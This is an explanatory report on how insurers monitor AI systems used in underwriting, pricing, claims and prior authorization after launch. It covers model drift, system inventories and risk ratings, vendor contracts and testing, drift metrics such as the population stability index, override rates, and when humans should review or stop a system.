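# Monitoring AI decisions in insurance and deciding when a human must intervene

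## How insurers use AI, and why its decisions need checking after launch

Insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to insure, what to charge, which medical treatment to approve and which claims to pay. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. A motor insurer might train a model on ten years of policies, including each driver's age, car, address and later claims, and use it to estimate what the next applicant will cost. Insurers use newer, text-generating systems to summarise medical reports or answer customers' questions.

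An insurer tests an AI system on past data before launch. The system then makes or influences decisions about people for months or years, during which the customers, the price of repairs and the software may change. Two safeguards apply in that period. Monitoring means checking the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Human intervention means that a person makes the decision, reviews or overrides the system's decision, or stops the system.

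The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) is a global association of supervisors, the public authorities that oversee insurers. Its application papers, including the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), give advice and examples of good practice but are not binding. In the United States, the states supervise insurance, and their chief regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules that each state may adopt. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the European Union's authority for the sector. Trade groups such as the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) represent the industry, and consumer representatives speak for policyholders at the NAIC. Insurance Business' *NAIC highlights AI challenges in health insurance sector* reports that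 one of these representatives, Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program, acknowledges that AI works well in many cases but warns that it is also causing harm, especially in health insurance.

### What the systems do

Human involvement in AI decisions varies widely between uses. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a 2025 NAIC staff report, DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues asked health insurers to sort their systems by level of human involvement. A system may decide with no person involved, recommend an answer to someone who then decides, or only supply information.

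Some AI systems make decisions in underwriting, where the insurer accepts or refuses an applicant and sets the terms. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* that motor and life insurers use AI, or plan to, to approve and refuse applications automatically. Home insurers favour more limited tasks, such as checking an applicant's statements about the property and processing renewals.

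Pricing is harder to classify because actuaries choose and approve the model, but once it is running it sets each customer's premium and nobody looks at the individual figure. Motor and home insurers use machine learning to score risks and calculate how much prices should differ between groups of customers, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Health insurers have been slower. In early 2025, many were researching AI for calculating rates, but none had it in production, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025).

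AI systems used in claims mostly make recommendations. Nearly half of the motor insurers surveyed by the NAIC already gave information from an AI system to their adjusters, the employees who settle claims. Some also used AI to assess damage from photographs or calculate settlement amounts. Among home insurers, the most common use, at nearly 23% according to Cole and colleagues, was subrogation, which means recovering the payout from whoever caused the loss.

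Prior authorization is the approval that a health insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments. In the market for individual health policies, DeFrain and colleagues found that 68% of insurers used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review requests for approval, while 12% did so to review them for denial. One company said its model either approves a request or passes it to a person for the normal review. Other systems only prepare the file, for instance by pulling the relevant facts out of scanned medical records for a clinician to read. Insurers told state regulators that AI and new data standards should let them approve 80% of complete requests within minutes in 2027, up from about 20%, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*.

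Fraud detection works similarly. The system flags suspicious claims for an investigator, but it may clear harmless-looking claims for quick payment without human review. An honest customer whose claim is wrongly flagged still waits weeks, even if the investigator finds nothing.

In customer service, chatbots answer routine questions and carry out simple transactions at any hour. They rarely make adverse decisions, which are decisions against the customer such as a refusal or a higher premium, but their mistakes can still do harm. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that their policy does not cover storm damage, the customer may never file a claim. One health insurer has its call-centre staff check the chatbot's answers against older sources.

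Regulators and the ACLI disagree about whether a system that only recommends needs the same scrutiny as one that decides. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), regulators were working on a questionnaire for examining insurers' AI in December 2025, and the ACLI asked them to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. The regulators declined, saying that such systems still influence the people who decide. Their reasoning seems right, at least for monitoring, because a faulty recommendation does about as much harm as a faulty decision if staff accept nearly every recommendation.

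### How many insurers use AI

The fullest figures come from four surveys, mostly of larger companies, that American state regulators ran through the NAIC between 2021 and 2025. Of the companies surveyed, 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it.

These four numbers are hard to compare. Humphreys points out that the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a statistical method insurers have long used for pricing, while the motor and home surveys left them out. The broader definition may explain part of the health insurers' lead, and it makes the life insurers' low figure more striking. The motor survey also dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and probably understates today's use. The motor, home and life figures include insurers that were only exploring AI, whereas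 the 84% sometimes quoted beside them for health insurers covers only those already using it when surveyed.

The breakdown by function below comes from Cole and colleagues and again includes companies that were only planning or exploring AI use. It omits life insurers because their published shares (75% in underwriting, 80% in marketing) exceed the 58% that reported any interest in AI.

| Function | Motor (2021) | Home (2023) | Health (2025) |
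|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| Fraud detection | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| Underwriting | 31% | 62% | not listed |
| Pricing (for health, also plan design) | 40% | 46% | 63% |
| Marketing and sales | 53% | 53% | 57% |

Fewer systems are in production than readers might infer from the table. Of the 93 health insurers, 42 had AI in production for fraud detection and 31 for claims.

Full automation looks rare in survey data. DeFrain and colleagues asked insurers what percentage of their algorithms, excluding generalized linear models, ran with no human intervention. Of 84 health insurers, 54 answered zero (some of them use no AI for decisions at all), 21 answered 5%, and only two gave answers as high as 75%. But these percentages are shares of algorithms, not decisions, and a single model that fast-tracks small claims can settle more cases than all of a company's other tools handle.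 One irritated respondent raised this problem, asking whether to measure "by count of decisions or by impact of decisions."

EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation found that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers in Europe already used AI, most of it conventional machine learning. Generative AI has spread since. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) drew answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most were still testing concepts. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices or drafting emails, and 36% were customer-facing, according to EIOPA's announcement of the results (2026). In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, the lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026) read the answers as showing little appetite for letting AI agents act alone, particularly with customers.

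### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

A test before launch uses cases that the insurer already has, so it can't measure how well the system will handle next year's. The NAIC calls the general problem model drift, which it defines as "the decay of a model's performance over time", and its causes need different checks.

Data drift occurs when the cases a model receives start to differ from those the insurer built it on. Suppose a motor insurer has always sold through agents in small towns, and then starts selling through a price-comparison website. Applications now arrive from young drivers in large cities. The model still returns a price for each of them, but the data used to build it included few drivers like these, so its estimates may be poor.

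In concept drift, the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose an insurer built its pricing model when the average repair cost \$4,000, and the model puts a certain driver's chance of a claim next year at 5%. The expected cost is 0.05 × \$4,000 = \$200. If parts and labour then push the average repair to \$5,000, the expected cost rises to 0.05 × \$5,000 = \$250, and the insurer undercharges by \$50 on every such policy. Nothing on the application form shows the change, because the driver, the car and the roads are the same. The model may still rank drivers correctly from safest to riskiest while every price is too low. If repair costs rise faster for electric cars than for petrol cars, the ranking becomes wrong too, and an insurer that responds by raising all premiums makes petrol car owners pay part of the shortfall on electric cars. The IAIS warns that when a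 model does not adapt to a changing market, the insurer can under- or overcharge, with consequences for its own balance sheet.

Definitions of "concept drift" vary. The IAIS uses the term for any change in the underlying distribution of the data, which includes data drift. Distinguishing the two is useful because an insurer can detect data drift as soon as new applications arrive, but may not be able to detect concept drift until claims come in.

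Some models update themselves as new information arrives, and so move away from the last version that anyone at the company approved. For example, a fraud model might learn from the findings of investigators, who look mainly at the claims it flags. If it starts out flagging one district heavily, most of the fraud they find will be in that district, and the next update will make the model flag that district even more. The IAIS lists this capacity to adapt among the factors that raise a system's risk, especially when the updates happen in close to real time.

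Changes can also come from outside the company. Of the 78 health insurers that were using AI, only eight had developed it wholly in-house. Most of the others relied at least partly on vendor systems, meaning AI systems or components that an insurer buys or rents from another company. For example, a vendor might update the software that estimates repair costs from photographs, causing the estimate for the same dented door to drop by a tenth overnight. The insurer has changed nothing, but its test results apply only to the old version. A vendor may also add AI to software that had none when the insurer bought it. One health insurer told DeFrain and colleagues that it surveys its vendors periodically to find such cases.

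Finally, the system can stay the same while staff put it to a new use. Some health insurers have models that predict which members are likely to fall seriously ill, so that a care manager can call and offer support. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary phone call. If the pricing team used the same scores to quote a premium to a large employer, the same false alarm would cost money, and no one would have tested the model for that purpose.

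These failures are all hard to notice because the software doesn't crash and each premium or recommendation looks plausible on its own. Many companies do look for the problem. Humphreys reports that 63 health insurers told the NAIC they test for model drift, while 25 said they do not.

### How people can step in

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it, as when a doctor must sign every denial of treatment. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a claims manager follows the day's automatic payouts and holds back one that looks odd. The second arrangement is much cheaper for an insurer with thousands of small claims a day, but it depends on the manager noticing problems.

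Staff can also check a sample of past decisions. They can refund an overcharged premium, but they can't undo the weeks a patient spent waiting for an operation. Customers can request a review themselves, but only if they know there is something to contest and have the energy to contest it. The insurer must also have a procedure for this, and only 24 of 84 health insurers told DeFrain and colleagues that applicants could contest an adverse underwriting decision. Many of the other 60 may have few such decisions to contest, because federal law has largely barred American health insurers from refusing individual applicants on grounds of health since 2014.

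The last resort is to stop the system. The IAIS suggests that insurers consider "kill switches", which shut a system down under preset conditions, particularly for vendor systems whose inner workings the insurer cannot inspect. Claims keep arriving after a shutdown, so the insurer needs an older system or enough trained staff to handle them.

A reviewer who overturns a wrongly refused claim helps one customer, but the model will refuse the next such claim in the same way. Suspending or repairing the model protects later customers, but the insurer must also go back through its files to help people the model has already refused. The two kinds of intervention also need different information. A reviewer reading one file can see that a doctor's letter is missing, but not that premiums in one postcode have crept 5% too high, because each premium looks reasonable on its own. The insurer can find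 that error only by measuring across many cases, and someone with the authority to suspend the system then has to act on it.

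## Listing the systems, rating their risk and getting access to vendors' systems

Monitoring starts with an inventory of the AI systems an insurer uses. Each system needs a risk rating, which determines how closely the insurer monitors the system and how much human review its decisions get. If a claims tool is missing from the inventory or rated too low, its mistakes can go on for a long time before anyone looks for them.

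### What goes on the list

Compiling the list is hard because many tools come into use without a formal decision to adopt them. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, described how this usually happens to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) in August. A trial works, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that it never updated the process around it. An insurer will therefore find more systems by asking each department how it makes its decisions than by asking the IT department what AI it has bought.

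In the August draft of their questionnaire, the regulators ask for each model's name, description, department and risk level, the wider use it belongs to, and its effects on customers and on the insurer's finances. The IAIS gives examples of a much fuller record for high-risk systems, including why the insurer uses AI for the task, who designed the system, where the data came from, what level of performance is good enough and which groups of customers the system might disadvantage. The insurer should also keep the code, the training data and the settings. If a customer disputes a premium from eighteen months ago and the insurer has refitted the model every month since, nobody can reconstruct how the model reached that price without those files.

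Insurers also have to decide what counts as one entry. A single claims system may contain one model that reads invoices, another that estimates costs and a third that looks for fraud. Under the American draft, insurers would report the number of both systems and models. Imsirovic argued that newer systems need controls on the model's instructions, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions, as well as on the model itself. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a tenfold increase in computing budget improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59% with no retraining. Similarly, an insurer that lets its claims assistant issue payments changes the risk without changing the model, and the inventory should record this.

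The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, proposed that insurers report only their high-risk uses on the first form. The regulators declined because they wanted that form to cover all uses and later forms to focus on high-risk systems. An insurer likewise has reason to list all its systems before rating their risk, because nobody can check a department's judgement if it reports only the systems it considers risky.

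### Disputes over which models count

Insurers' associations wanted the IAIS to leave out statistical models that the industry has used for decades, especially generalized linear models (GLMs). In motor insurance, a GLM typically multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic of the driver. With a base price of \$500, a factor of 1.4 for drivers under 25 and a factor of 1.1 for city addresses, a driver under 25 in a city pays \$500 × 1.4 × 1.1 = \$770.

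The IAIS had adopted a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* lists the objections from a consultation that ended in February 2025. Insurance Europe and the Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) argued that GLMs do not act autonomously or adapt after launch, that people alone define their rules, and that supervisors already understand them. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents about 400 financial institutions, wanted to limit the definition to generative AI and deep neural networks, which would also have excluded decision trees and random forests. It reported that when some members preparing for the EU's AI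 Act tried to apply a broad definition literally, the number of software systems covered quickly became unmanageable.

The IAIS kept the OECD definition, partly because other standard-setters use it. It added a sentence saying that autonomy and adaptiveness distinguish AI systems from more traditional models, and its summary of changes describes the edits as excluding traditional mathematical models. But the final paper still advises insurers to consider whether models outside the definition carry the same risks, so the associations gained less than the summary suggests.

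Their case for leaving GLMs out is also weaker than it looks. People choose which characteristics go into a GLM, but the factor of 1.4 for young drivers is calculated from past claims. A neural network that an insurer trains once and then freezes adapts no more than a GLM does, and a GLM refitted every month changes more often. The advantage of a GLM is that an actuary can read the factor and ask whether it is justified. That supports a better explainability score, but the model still belongs on the list.

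American regulators left GLMs out of earlier versions of their questionnaire, but the August 2026 NAIC draft gives them their own columns. It notes that GLMs, like other machine learning techniques, can cause unfair discrimination and need effective governance. Separate columns seem a good compromise, since an examiner interested only in newer techniques can skip them.

The ACLI wanted the same regulators to exclude algorithms that only advise, but the regulators kept them in because advice influences decisions. The December 2025 minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) also record an argument for consistency with the NAIC's model bulletin, its 2023 guidance on insurers' use of AI. Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the bulletin already defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy, and Jamie Walker of Texas said the questionnaire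 should not introduce a different definition. Exempting advisory tools would also let an insurer take almost any system off the list by having an employee sign its output.

The regulators agreed to treat a model as having direct consumer impact if it automates or augments decisions about customers, which includes tools that recommend an answer. They left indirect effects for later. Walker accepted that the trial of the questionnaire should put direct risks first but warned that indirect ones can add up. The Geneva Association, an international insurance body, made a milder request to the IAIS that models which only process data get less oversight than those that make decisions. This is more reasonable because the models stay on the list, but a data-processing tool can also cause a wrongful denial, for example by leaving a doctor's letter out of a claim summary.

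### How regulators sort systems by risk

The IAIS offers sixteen criteria for rating a system's risk. Nine concern outcomes, such as the kind of decision the system affects, how many customers it could harm and how vulnerable they are, whether it could discriminate unlawfully, and what a failure would cost the insurer. One is the line of business, because an error matters more when the law requires people to buy the insurance. Another is how easily the insurer can reverse a decision and whether customers have an effective way to challenge it.

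The other seven concern the model and how the insurer uses it. Three of them are adaptability (how far the system updates itself), autonomy (how far people take part in the final decision) and reliance on third parties for systems and data, particularly when a few companies supply them. The remaining four are data quality, missing information, explainability and whether the insurer has the knowledge and resources to run the system lawfully.

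The IAIS gives no weights or thresholds for its criteria and says they are not a checklist. The IIF complained that the framework had no clear standard for separating higher from lower risk, and asked for fewer criteria and clearer metrics. It also feared that supervisors would treat the framework as an obligation. These complaints conflict, because a precise threshold would be easier for insurers to apply and for supervisors to enforce.

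The EU's AI Act takes a simpler approach and classifies a system by its use. It bans some uses, imposes extensive duties on high-risk ones and asks much less of the rest. According to the IAIS, the Act's high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An insurer can usually tell quickly whether a system qualifies, but the category is crude. It includes a life insurance pricing model used for 500 customers but not a motor pricing model used for a million. It also leaves out a tool that recommends denying medical claims, because that tool neither assesses applicants' risk nor sets prices. Other insurance law still applies to the systems left out. A European insurer would do well to treat the Act's category as a minimum.

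Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, reported that about half the states had adopted the NAIC's model bulletin in full or in part, and that regulators were developing a four-level risk scale, from low to unacceptable. Meanwhile, their questionnaire relies on each insurer's own view of which systems are high-risk, although regulators may ask how the insurer reached that view.

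Sixteen criteria are a lot to apply to dozens of systems. In a presentation to the NAIC group, Imsirovic suggested a shorter list of five factors: how important the decision is, how much the system can do by itself, how quickly it can change, whether the insurer can explain the results and how much the insurer depends on a third party. All five have a counterpart in the IAIS table. He added that the type of technology is a poor guide to the stakes. An AI agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need less governance than one that pays claims.

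### Rating three systems

Suppose an insurer scores three of its systems on eight of the IAIS criteria, from 1 for low risk to 3 for high risk. The first is a vendor's document search tool that helps claims staff find policy wordings. The second is a GLM that sets motor premiums for 600,000 drivers and is refitted every month by the company's actuaries. The third is a vendor's tool that recommends denying about 3,000 medical claims a year, and a doctor signs each denial. The scores below are illustrative, and another insurer could reasonably choose different ones.

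| Criterion | Document search | Motor pricing model | Medical claims tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Customers affected | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Line of business | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Adaptability | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reliance on third parties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 18 | 19 |

The document search has the lowest risk score, which fits the IAIS's remark that document retrieval carries less risk than determining claim payouts. The pricing model and the medical claims tool score almost the same, for different reasons. The pricing model affects every motor customer, changes monthly and sets prices that nobody reviews individually, but the insurer can correct most of its errors with refunds. The medical claims tool affects 3,000 people, or one for every 200 motor customers, but a mistake could prevent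 one of them from having an operation.

Adding up the scores hides this difference, and removing a single row can change the ranking. Without the row on third parties, the pricing model leads by 17 to 16. Using each system's highest score doesn't work either, because all three systems have at least one 3. The document search would count as high-risk only because it comes from a vendor.

A better method is to let the worst of the first four scores, which concern customers, set the overall rating. The document search is then low-risk and the other two are high-risk. A full rating would also consider the insurer's finances. The last four scores help the insurer choose the checks. Since the pricing model changes every month, someone should test each new version before it sets prices. The medical claims tool is hard to explain and belongs to a vendor, so the insurer needs good access terms and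 its own tests.

The medical claims tool's score of 1 for autonomy is suspect. It is low only because a doctor signs each denial, and the insurer doesn't yet know how carefully the doctors check. If the signature lowers the rating, the insurer will monitor the tool less and may never find out whether the doctors approve everything. The NAIC draft avoids this problem because it calls for a rating of inherent risk, which is the risk before counting any controls. Scored that way, the tool gets 3 for autonomy and a total of 21.

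The team that runs a system shouldn't settle such disagreements, because a high rating means more work for it. The IAIS wants the people who oversee a system to be independent of its development. GFIA suggested that committees and groups of experts from several disciplines are sometimes the best way to organise responsibility. For the medical claims tool, such a group needs a clinician, since an actuary can't judge what a month's delay would do to a patient. If the group can't agree, a named senior manager outside the business unit should decide and record the reasons. In close cases the higher rating is usually safer, because unnecessary checks take up staff time, while missing ones can leave patients without treatment.

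The board need not rate individual systems. The IIF objected that most board members are not trained technologists and should not have to scrutinise each deployment, and the IAIS changed its text so that senior management can take on many of these duties. The board can still approve the rating method and see the list of high-risk systems. The insurer should repeat the rating whenever it gives a system a new use or new permissions, or a vendor substantially changes the system.

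### What an insurer needs from a vendor

The vendor holds much of the information about its system that belongs in the insurer's inventory. The insurer needs to know what the vendor designed the system to do, where it performs badly, what data went into it and how often it changes. It also needs to know whose technology the system is built on, because a small vendor's claims tool may run on a large technology company's language model. The IAIS wants oversight to extend to these suppliers of suppliers. It advises insurers to get adequate information and reassurances about critical services, for example through contract clauses.

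One such clause gives the insurer a right to regular independent audits. Vendors may resist to protect their trade secrets, but the International Actuarial Association suggested that they could disclose information under a confidentiality agreement and give the supervisor the same information. An audit right matters most for questions that the insurer can't answer by using the system, such as whether the vendor had permission to use its training data.

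The contract should also require the vendor to provide the tool's output for each of the insurer's own cases, in a form that the insurer can compare with the eventual outcome. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough. A tool that reads medical records might be right 95% of the time across all the vendor's clients, but only 85% of the time for an insurer with many elderly members, whose files are longer and more complicated.

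Notice of updates is perhaps the most valuable contract term. Suppose the vendor of the repair-cost software plans to release a version that produces lower estimates. With 30 days' notice and early access, the insurer can run both versions on 1,000 old photographs and compare the estimates with the bills it paid. It might find that the old estimates were too high, or that the new ones are too low to cover customers' repairs. Without notice, it may learn of the change from complaints. The insurer should also ask for the right to postpone an update or return to the previous version, so that it can act on what it finds.

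Imsirovic acknowledged that testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to get. The IAIS therefore also recommends an exit plan with triggers set in advance, and regular tests of the fallback, which may be another system or manual work.

### Testing a system from the outside

Even when a vendor won't reveal how its system works, the insurer can examine its inputs and outputs. It can collect past cases whose correct answers it knows, run them through the system and count the errors. The insurer should keep these cases from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the system to them. Some of the cases should be unusual, because a system can do well on routine claims but badly on claims involving rare diseases.

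A test needs enough cases to catch uncommon errors. Suppose an update makes the medical claims tool wrongly recommend denial for 1 in 100 physiotherapy claims. A test on 100 randomly chosen physiotherapy claims has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of the errors. With 300 claims, the chance falls to about 5% (0.99^300). A vendor's demonstration on 20 files is therefore weak evidence that the tool has no such problem.

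By rerunning the same cases every month, an insurer can detect updates that the vendor didn't announce. This is straightforward for software that always gives the same answer to the same input. But generative AI can answer differently each time, as the International Actuarial Association pointed out to the IAIS, so the insurer must run each case several times and look for a shift larger than the usual variation.

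Staff can also change one detail in a file and submit it again. If a claim passes with one address and fails with another, the insurer can ask the vendor why. Staff can also enter impossible data, such as a treatment date before the patient's birth, to see whether the system rejects the file or returns a confident assessment.

The IAIS warns that complex models can combine a customer's address, job and shopping habits into a close proxy for ethnicity or gender. A test that changes only the address might miss this, so the insurer also has to compare results between groups of customers. None of these tests can reliably explain why the system made a particular decision, which a customer who challenges a denial wants to know. This hardly matters for a document search, but for the medical claims tool, the reviewing doctor must be able to justify the denial from the medical file without relying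 on the tool's recommendation.

### The dispute over equal oversight

The IAIS expects insurers to oversee a vendor's AI system as closely as one they developed themselves. The IIF called this unrealistic given how the market works. It preferred the NAIC's bulletin, which it described as focusing on due diligence and contractual rights. The bulletin expects certain contract terms only "where appropriate and available". The IIF also argued that oversight should depend on how central a system is to the business and on whether the vendor trained it on the insurer's data or its own data.

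Other respondents described similar difficulties. Japan's General Insurance Association said that developers of generative AI may not disclose the necessary information or agree to put it in a contract. The Insurance Council of Australia worried that suppliers might stop working with an insurer that made stricter demands than its competitors, and suggested an industry-wide approach. It also said that claims handling could suffer after a catastrophe, or when customers choose suppliers that the insurer has no contract with.

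GFIA asked the IAIS to distinguish between three kinds of purchase:

- **A foundation model as a component.** The insurer builds its own system on a general-purpose model from a large technology company. It can do little to validate that model but can compare its performance with others'.
- **A complete AI system.** An insurer might buy an underwriting algorithm that uses a foundation model inside. GFIA argued that the insurer doesn't need access to the foundation model and can instead test the whole system's accuracy, and possibly check for unlawful discrimination, on a representative sample of past cases.
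- **Software with a minor AI feature.** GFIA's example was a contract management program that can also search contracts with generative AI. It doubted that a regulatory evaluation would be meaningful, and feared that insurers might have to list, rate and validate such features anyway.

GFIA also argued that when a service provider uses AI in its own work, the insurer can't be expected to control a decision that belongs to the provider.

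The IAIS made no changes in response to GFIA's distinctions. It pointed to its existing core principles, which require insurers to keep at least the same degree of oversight over material activities they outsource as over those they perform themselves, and said that explicitly mentioning proportionate oversight might conflict with these principles or cause confusion. It told the IIF that the paper creates no new requirements and that it had checked every "should" in the section against the principles. It also refused GFIA's request to limit insurers' responsibility to what they can control, writing that "insurers should only implement solutions they understand and can control".

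The IAIS was right to refuse. The customer has a contract with the insurer and usually can't choose, or even identify, the vendor. If the insurer were responsible only for what it controls, it could reduce its responsibility by signing a contract that gave it less control. But the IAIS didn't really answer the IIF's practical point that an insurer can't inspect a vendor's system as it would its own if it can't see the code. The two positions are compatible if "the same level of oversight" means reaching the same confidence in the results by other methods, such as a larger outside test or closer human review. If the insurer can't reach that confidence, it shouldn't use the system for that purpose.

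GFIA's categories are useful for choosing those methods but less useful for deciding how much oversight a purchase needs. The contract search is low-risk because little depends on it, not because it is a minor feature of a larger program. A minor AI feature in a claims platform might recommend denials. Likewise, if an outside firm uses AI to review medical claims for the insurer, the patients are still the insurer's customers, and the insurer should at least ask how the firm uses it.

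A single insurer has limited power to make a large technology company answer such questions, but regulators may eventually ask vendors some of them directly. In late 2025, an NAIC working group sought comment on a risk-based framework for regulating data and model vendors, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025).

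## What to measure once a system is in use

An insurer learns in stages how well an AI system works. The insurer can check the incoming data immediately and the system's outputs seconds later. Reviewers and customers react over the following weeks, but the final cost of a claim may take years to emerge. Early measures give faster warnings but are weaker evidence of whether the decisions were right.

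### Missing data and data drift

The first thing to check is whether the data has arrived. Suppose a motor insurer buys mileage figures from a supplier, and its pricing model assumes 10,000 miles a year whenever a figure is missing. If the supplier changes its file format, the share of missing figures might jump from 2% to 30%. The model would still price every policy, but among drivers whose mileage is missing, it would overcharge those who drive much less than 10,000 miles and undercharge those who drive much more. The insurer could catch this right away by counting the missing figures every day.

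Data drift takes more work to measure, because the insurer has to compare today's customers with those in the data it used to build the model. A common tool is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check their credit-scoring models. The insurer sorts customers into bins, such as age bands, and compares each bin's expected share, taken from the original data, with its actual share now:

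PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one bin can't cancel out a rise in another. In this example, a motor insurer's customers have become older:

| Driver's age | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
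|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| 30 to 44 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 45 to 59 | 25% | 28% | 0.03 | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| 60 and over | 25% | 37% | 0.12 | 0.392 | 0.047 |

The products add up to about 0.11. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that these cut-offs are only rules of thumb, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of customers and bins. With ten equal bins and 100 applications a month, chance would push the PSI above 0.1 in more than a third of months.

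Standard significance tests have the opposite problem, because they can flag differences that hardly matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test finds a significant change. They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the table above it is 15 + 20 + 25 + 25 = 85%, which managers can understand without knowing about logarithms.

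A high PSI doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a model built on data from plenty of older drivers may still price them well when their share grows. The model can also misprice drivers while the PSI stays low. Suppose the share of drivers aged 60 and over stays at 25%, but their average age rises from 66 to 76 and their expected claims rise from \$400 to \$520 a year. If the model uses the same age bands as the PSI, it undercharges these drivers by an average of \$120 a year, while the PSI stays at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise checking the ungrouped data too, which would catch this change but not a rise in accidents among drivers whose ages had stayed the same.

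### Approvals, premiums and scores

Insurers can also count blanks and calculate the PSI for a system's outputs. Nirvana's *We're not just monitoring input data, we're monitoring what the models output* describes such checks on the scores behind the company's insurance prices. Each score must fall within a valid range, and a minimum share of customers must receive one, so that staff notice if a run skips a whole group. Nirvana also compares scores from consecutive days for customers whose data is the same, because those scores should hardly change. Nirvana is describing its own practice and gives no results, but the checks take little work and don't require knowing outcomes.

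Overall approval rates and average premiums are easy to track, but they can hide changes that offset each other. Suppose a health insurer receives 250 physiotherapy claims and 750 other claims a month and denies 10% of each, or 100 in all. After an update, its AI tool denies 16% of the physiotherapy claims (40) and 8% of the others (60). The total is still 100, so the insurer will notice the change only if it tracks denials by type of treatment.

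A refitted model needs a further check, because two versions can agree on some customers and differ sharply on others. In the earlier pricing example, the base price is \$500. If a refit lowers the factor for young drivers from 1.4 to 1.2 and raises the factor for city addresses from 1.1 to 1.3, the price for a young driver in the city barely changes, from \$770 to \$780. But the price for a young driver in the country falls from \$700 to \$600, and the price for an older driver in the city rises from \$550 to \$650.

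*Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a pricing model changes when it is updated. For each characteristic, the measure takes the gap between its effect in the old model and in the new one, squares it and averages it over customers. The results are then added up. In tests on three public motor insurance datasets, GLMs were stable if the numerical inputs were centred, for example by recording age as a difference from the average age. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a flexible curve for each characteristic and for some pairs, offered a compromise between stability and accuracy. Keeping a model's settings fixed from one update to the next could make it much more stable with almost no loss of accuracy. A stable model can still be wrong, and if an insurer's customers have changed, the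 effects in its model should change too.

### How reviewers and customers react

The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that human reviewers change. Suppose a tool recommends denying 250 medical claims a month and doctors normally reverse 10 of them, a rate of 4%. If they reverse 30 in the month after a vendor's update, the rate has tripled to 12%, which strongly suggests that the update made the tool worse. A steady 4% is harder to interpret. The tool may be good, or the doctors may be signing without reading, and the insurer can find out only by testing the reviewers separately. If doctors see only the recommended denials, the rate also misses any claim that the tool wrongly approved.

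The insurer should count complaints per 1,000 adverse decisions, because the raw number grows with the business. But many people whom the insurer may have harmed never complain, and even a determined customer may lack the evidence to object. In its comments to the IAIS, the NAIC described neural networks that score a roof's condition from aerial photographs. A homeowner can't take a comparable photograph, so the NAIC suggested letting customers submit an alternative, such as a roof inspector's report.

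Appeal figures alone don't show how often an insurer wrongly denies claims. Suppose a health insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 20 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 12. It has reversed 60% of the appealed denials and 1.2% of all denials, but neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has re-examined the other 980 and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The insurer can get a better estimate by having a clinician review 100 of the 980 files, chosen at random, without seeing the original decision. If 8 of these denials turn out to be wrong, about 78 of the 980 probably are too. Adding the 12 reversed on appeal gives about 90 wrong denials, or 9% of all denials. The sample is small, so the rate among the 980 could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

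### Why true outcomes arrive late or never

A motor policy usually lasts a year, so the insurer can't count a policy's claims until the year is over. Some customers report accidents late, and a person injured in December may still be in treatment two years later. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and when its outcome is known the blind period, and says it lasts months to years for insurance claims.

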